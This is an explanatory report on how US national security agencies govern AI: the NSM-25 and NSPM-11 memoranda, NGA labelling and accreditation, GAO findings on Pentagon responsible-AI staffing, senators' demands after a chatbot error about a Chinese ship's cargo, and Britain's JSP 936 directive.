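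The Pentagon's best-known AI rule, Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot whose answer leads people to board the wrong ship.

### The 2024 rule on warning readers

In October 2024 President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), and the White House issued a framework alongside it for managing the risks of AI in national security. The framework banned a short list of uses. It prohibited agencies from circulating reports or analysis based solely on AI output unless they gave readers enough warning to recognise that.

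The word "solely" left a large loophole. Suppose a chatbot concludes that a ship is carrying centrifuge parts, and an analyst adds a paragraph about the ship's route. The report is arguably no longer based solely on AI output, even though the claim about the cargo came from the chatbot.

It is unclear whether the ban covered the report on the Chinese ship. The chatbot apparently supplied the conclusion about the cargo, and the analyst also used AI to format the report. But a person chose the question, and the chatbot drew on intercepts that other people had collected. A rule that applied to each important claim would have been harder to avoid.

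The framework also set stricter requirements for "high-impact" AI, which broadly meant systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that could seriously affect national security or people's rights. Agencies had to assess the risks of such a system, test it in realistic conditions and train its users. A chatbot used to help decide whether to board a Chinese ship would seem to qualify. But an agency could easily have classified it as an office tool, since most people use it as one.

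President Trump replaced NSM-25 on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance" without naming the framework. The clause very likely ends the ban anyway, because the framework was the main guidance associated with NSM-25. An agency that had copied the ban into its own policy might still apply it, because under the new memorandum agencies are to revise their policies only after new central guidance comes out.

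The framework was in force for most of the spring, so its repeal probably doesn't explain why the report on the Chinese ship lacked a prominent label. Either somebody ignored the ban or it was too narrow to cover the case.

### What NSPM-11 requires instead

NSPM-11 gave officials until 3 September (90 days) to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems. They had until 3 October (120 days) to submit standard testing methods for White House review and to develop a training curriculum that covers AI's limitations as well as its capabilities. September and October news coverage of military AI oversight doesn't mention a finished policy. Some of the new guidance may never become public, since the memorandum calls for a classified annex.

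The memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable, which it defines as the ability to perform "as required, without failure, under given conditions". For an image detector, officials could, for example, specify the share of missile launchers it must find in clear weather. The definition is harder to apply to a chatbot that will answer any question an analyst types, and the memorandum doesn't set an acceptable error rate for either.

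NSPM-11 keeps commanders and agency heads accountable, but it does so in a passage about free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy that doesn't mention factual errors in intelligence. The memorandum also has no equivalent of the old requirement to warn readers, though the new governance policy could restore it.

The administration argues that earlier governments "imposed undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) promises to get the best systems to military and intelligence staff while ensuring responsible use. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. This dispute is mostly about what AI might do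 to Americans, which is a separate problem from false claims about a foreign ship's cargo.

### Labels, accreditation and a report written by AI

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery, has gone further than most in telling people what its AI can do. In 2024 it began a pilot scheme to accredit computer-vision models, evaluating each against a common standard so that users elsewhere in government don't have to rely on the developer's claims.

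Accreditation could have helped with a program like the Air Force's missile detector, which failed when the viewing angle changed. A useful certificate would state which angles, sensors and weather conditions the agency had tested the model on. But it would describe average performance, so an analyst would still need to check the image behind each alarm. The pilot covered image models, and accrediting a detector doesn't make a chatbot's summary of its results more reliable.

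NGA also labels AI-generated products. In June 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then its director, said the agency was circulating intelligence in a standard template that no human had worked on. Such products are simple to label because they are entirely machine-generated.

Most AI-assisted reports are hard to label because they mix human and machine work. "AI helped to produce this report" could mean that a chatbot corrected the spelling or that it supplied the only evidence of nuclear cargo. If every report carries the same sentence, readers will soon ignore it. A label is more useful if it names the claim that came from AI, such as the identification of the cargo.

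Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reported in April that the CIA had also used AI to write an intelligence report with no human involvement. Semafor doesn't identify the report's subject, its readers or the system that wrote it, or say whether anyone checked it. The report may have been a trial on a harmless topic. The 2024 framework was still in force, so the report should have carried a warning if the CIA circulated it, but Semafor doesn't mention one.

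The claim that the CIA's report was the first of its kind is also doubtful. Semafor says only that it "may be", and NGA's templates came at least ten months earlier. The CIA's report could still have been the first if it was a written assessment and NGA's were standard notices about what a detector had found.

### The officials' case for speed

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Pentagon's Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy in January 2026, promising to "unleash experimentation" and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers", as Hindustan Times reports. In a speech that month, he argued that the risks of "moving too slowly" outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment", according to KJZZ. Alignment here means how closely an AI system does what its users intend. The strategy also lets officials waive requirements not set by law, which could include most of the Pentagon's own AI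 guidance.

CIA Director John Ratcliffe made a similar case in the summer, saying, "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech" (quoted in DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*).

The argument behind this is sound. An agency that waits for a perfect tool will keep missing things that an imperfect one would have found, and no one investigates the intercepts that analysts had no time to read. If China's intelligence services use AI to work faster, American caution also carries a risk. But an agency can use a chatbot now and still check its claims against the manifest.

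Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said that its GenAI.mil platform grew from 80,000 users in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, according to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*. The June figure is about 43 per cent of the department's 3.5 million workers.

Michael's favourite example is an annual report to Congress, which he said AI could draft in five hours instead of 200 hours of staff time (Fortune, 2026). He didn't say whether the five hours included checking. This is a good use for a language model because the office that signs the report ran the programme and can recognise a mistake. An analyst asking about someone else's cargo lacks that first-hand knowledge.

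Commercial models are also moving onto secret networks. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, according to *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren. The department plans to use the companies' technology to combine data and support decisions in military operations. More analysts will then be able to use a chatbot the way the analyst in the ship episode did.

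Officials told CNN that there is no single standard for checking AI output. Hindustan Times reports that different parts of the government use different systems with different rules. Another source said there was "no real guidance" on how having a person involved in AI-assisted targeting would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly forces.

These statements are consistent with the existence of Directives 203 and 206, which set standards for the finished report. The directives don't specify how often a chatbot may misread a manifest before an agency stops using it, or who must reopen the manifest.

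### What the GAO found

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, reviews the Pentagon's AI safeguards. It describes a system in which a central office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), writes the guidance and the department's many components carry it out. In 2022 the Pentagon drew up 64 tasks, called lines of effort, to put the six tenets into practice. By February 2026 it had reported 378 uses of AI.

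The department authorised ten posts, including one for an AI ethicist, in the CDAO's central Responsible AI Division in 2023, but only three were filled in February 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). That is one person for every 126 reported uses of AI. The ratio somewhat overstates the shortage because the components have their own responsible AI staff, but the division is supposed to write the tools and advice those staff use.

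Military Times reports that 29 of the 64 tasks (45 per cent) were still incomplete by April 2026. A minor training document counts the same as a major testing system, so the figure is a rough guide to how much protection is missing.

The main forum for coordinating the work, the Responsible AI Working Council, didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including writing guidance on generative AI. The small staff apparently couldn't do both. Four components told GAO that more collaboration could have helped with problems they ran into during the gap. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* gives uneven interpretations of the guidance as an example of an issue the council should resolve. The council has resumed meeting but still has no charter.

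GAO also asked ten components about one AI project each. They included Special Operations Command, the Defense Intelligence Agency and NGA:

| Response | Number out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Had set up an oversight body in guidance, or taken steps to | 9 |
| Had taken steps to establish oversight activities in guidance | 7 |
| Had identified risks in using the project in operations | 6 |
| Said that sharing tools and good practice would help | 6 |
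| Said the project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets | 4 |
| Didn't know whether anyone would monitor the project after deployment | 3 |

The four projects that reported no risks may deserve more attention than the six that reported some, because identifying risks is part of doing the job properly. Czyz told NPR that some projects were at an early stage, which could explain why officials didn't know about later monitoring. Requirements that don't match the tenets are harder to excuse, since developers build and test a system against its requirements.

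GAO says the survey's results don't generalise, so they can't show how common these problems are across the other 368 uses. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI (systems that carry out several steps on their own), but may not have included chatbots for reading intelligence. Nothing published from the survey links Special Operations Command's answers to the Chinese ship.

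Bot Mutiny reports that the Marine Corps said Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. The analyst who asked about the Chinese ship probably worked on a classified network, and the Pentagon is now putting more commercial models on such networks. The Air Force said that companies wouldn't reveal enough about their models' data and algorithms, which makes it harder for the government to predict where the models will fail.

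The Pentagon agreed by email with both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing needs. But CDAO officials had told the reviewers that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation that had put their office under the research and engineering chief, the post held by Michael. By 22 October the department had carried out neither recommendation, a GAO representative told NPR. Eight days is too short to judge the department's response, so its record on earlier advice is more informative.

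The Pentagon has been slow to act on an earlier GAO recommendation to set a timeline for working out who belongs to its AI workforce. The department partly agreed, and in August 2024 it planned to have the relevant jobs labelled by September 2026. A year later it had given GAO no further information. GAO has now asked Congress to consider ordering the department to act on this and another old recommendation.

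### The senators' letter and Congress

Three senior Democrats, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, wrote to Hegseth and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, a few days after CNN's story. They asked that inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of government departments, have unrestricted access to records of the Chinese ship episode and the Minab school strike. They also asked about any other serious failures that the public hasn't heard about, according to Gulf News.

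An inspector general with access to the chat, the manifest and the intercepts could establish what kind of error the chatbot made, which journalists can't do. Neither Gulf News nor Military Times, which discussed the letter in October, reports that any inspector general has opened an inquiry. The senators' party is in the minority, so they have limited power to force one.

The senators argue in their letter that strong standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". That is unrealistic, since no standard has kept human errors out of intelligence either. Their focus on reports that could lead to action against a nuclear-armed country is more realistic, because those reports are few enough to check thoroughly.

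They also criticise the revocation of NSM-25 and accuse the Pentagon of treating governance as an obstacle to adopting AI. That accusation fits Hegseth's own words fairly well. The revocation is a reason to worry about future reports, but it came too late to explain the Minab strike and probably too late to explain the ship episode.

The defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to form a team to assess AI models and to produce a department-wide assessment framework by mid-2027. This could give the department a common way to test its tools, but it wouldn't by itself require analysts to check a chatbot's answer against the manifest. Reed has called for Congress to set clearer "rules of the road" for military AI.

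### The British directive

The main AI rules of Britain's Ministry of Defence take a stronger form than the Pentagon's memo. They are set out in Joint Service Publication 936, on dependable AI, from November 2024, the first part of which is a directive that the ministry's staff must follow. It requires the main parts of the ministry to have a named senior officer who answers for the responsible use of AI. This should leave less doubt about who was supposed to have assessed a tool's risks if it causes harm.

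The British rules also have limits. They are internal policy, so the ministry can change them without asking Parliament. They mainly concern AI systems and the people responsible for them, and a chatbot that complies with them can still misread a bill of lading.

It is also hard to tell how well the ministry follows its directive. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises these senior officers' work on governance, risk management and training, but much of that work was still preparatory, and the ministry was reporting on itself. The Pentagon looks worse partly because GAO, an outside body, counted its empty posts and unfinished tasks.
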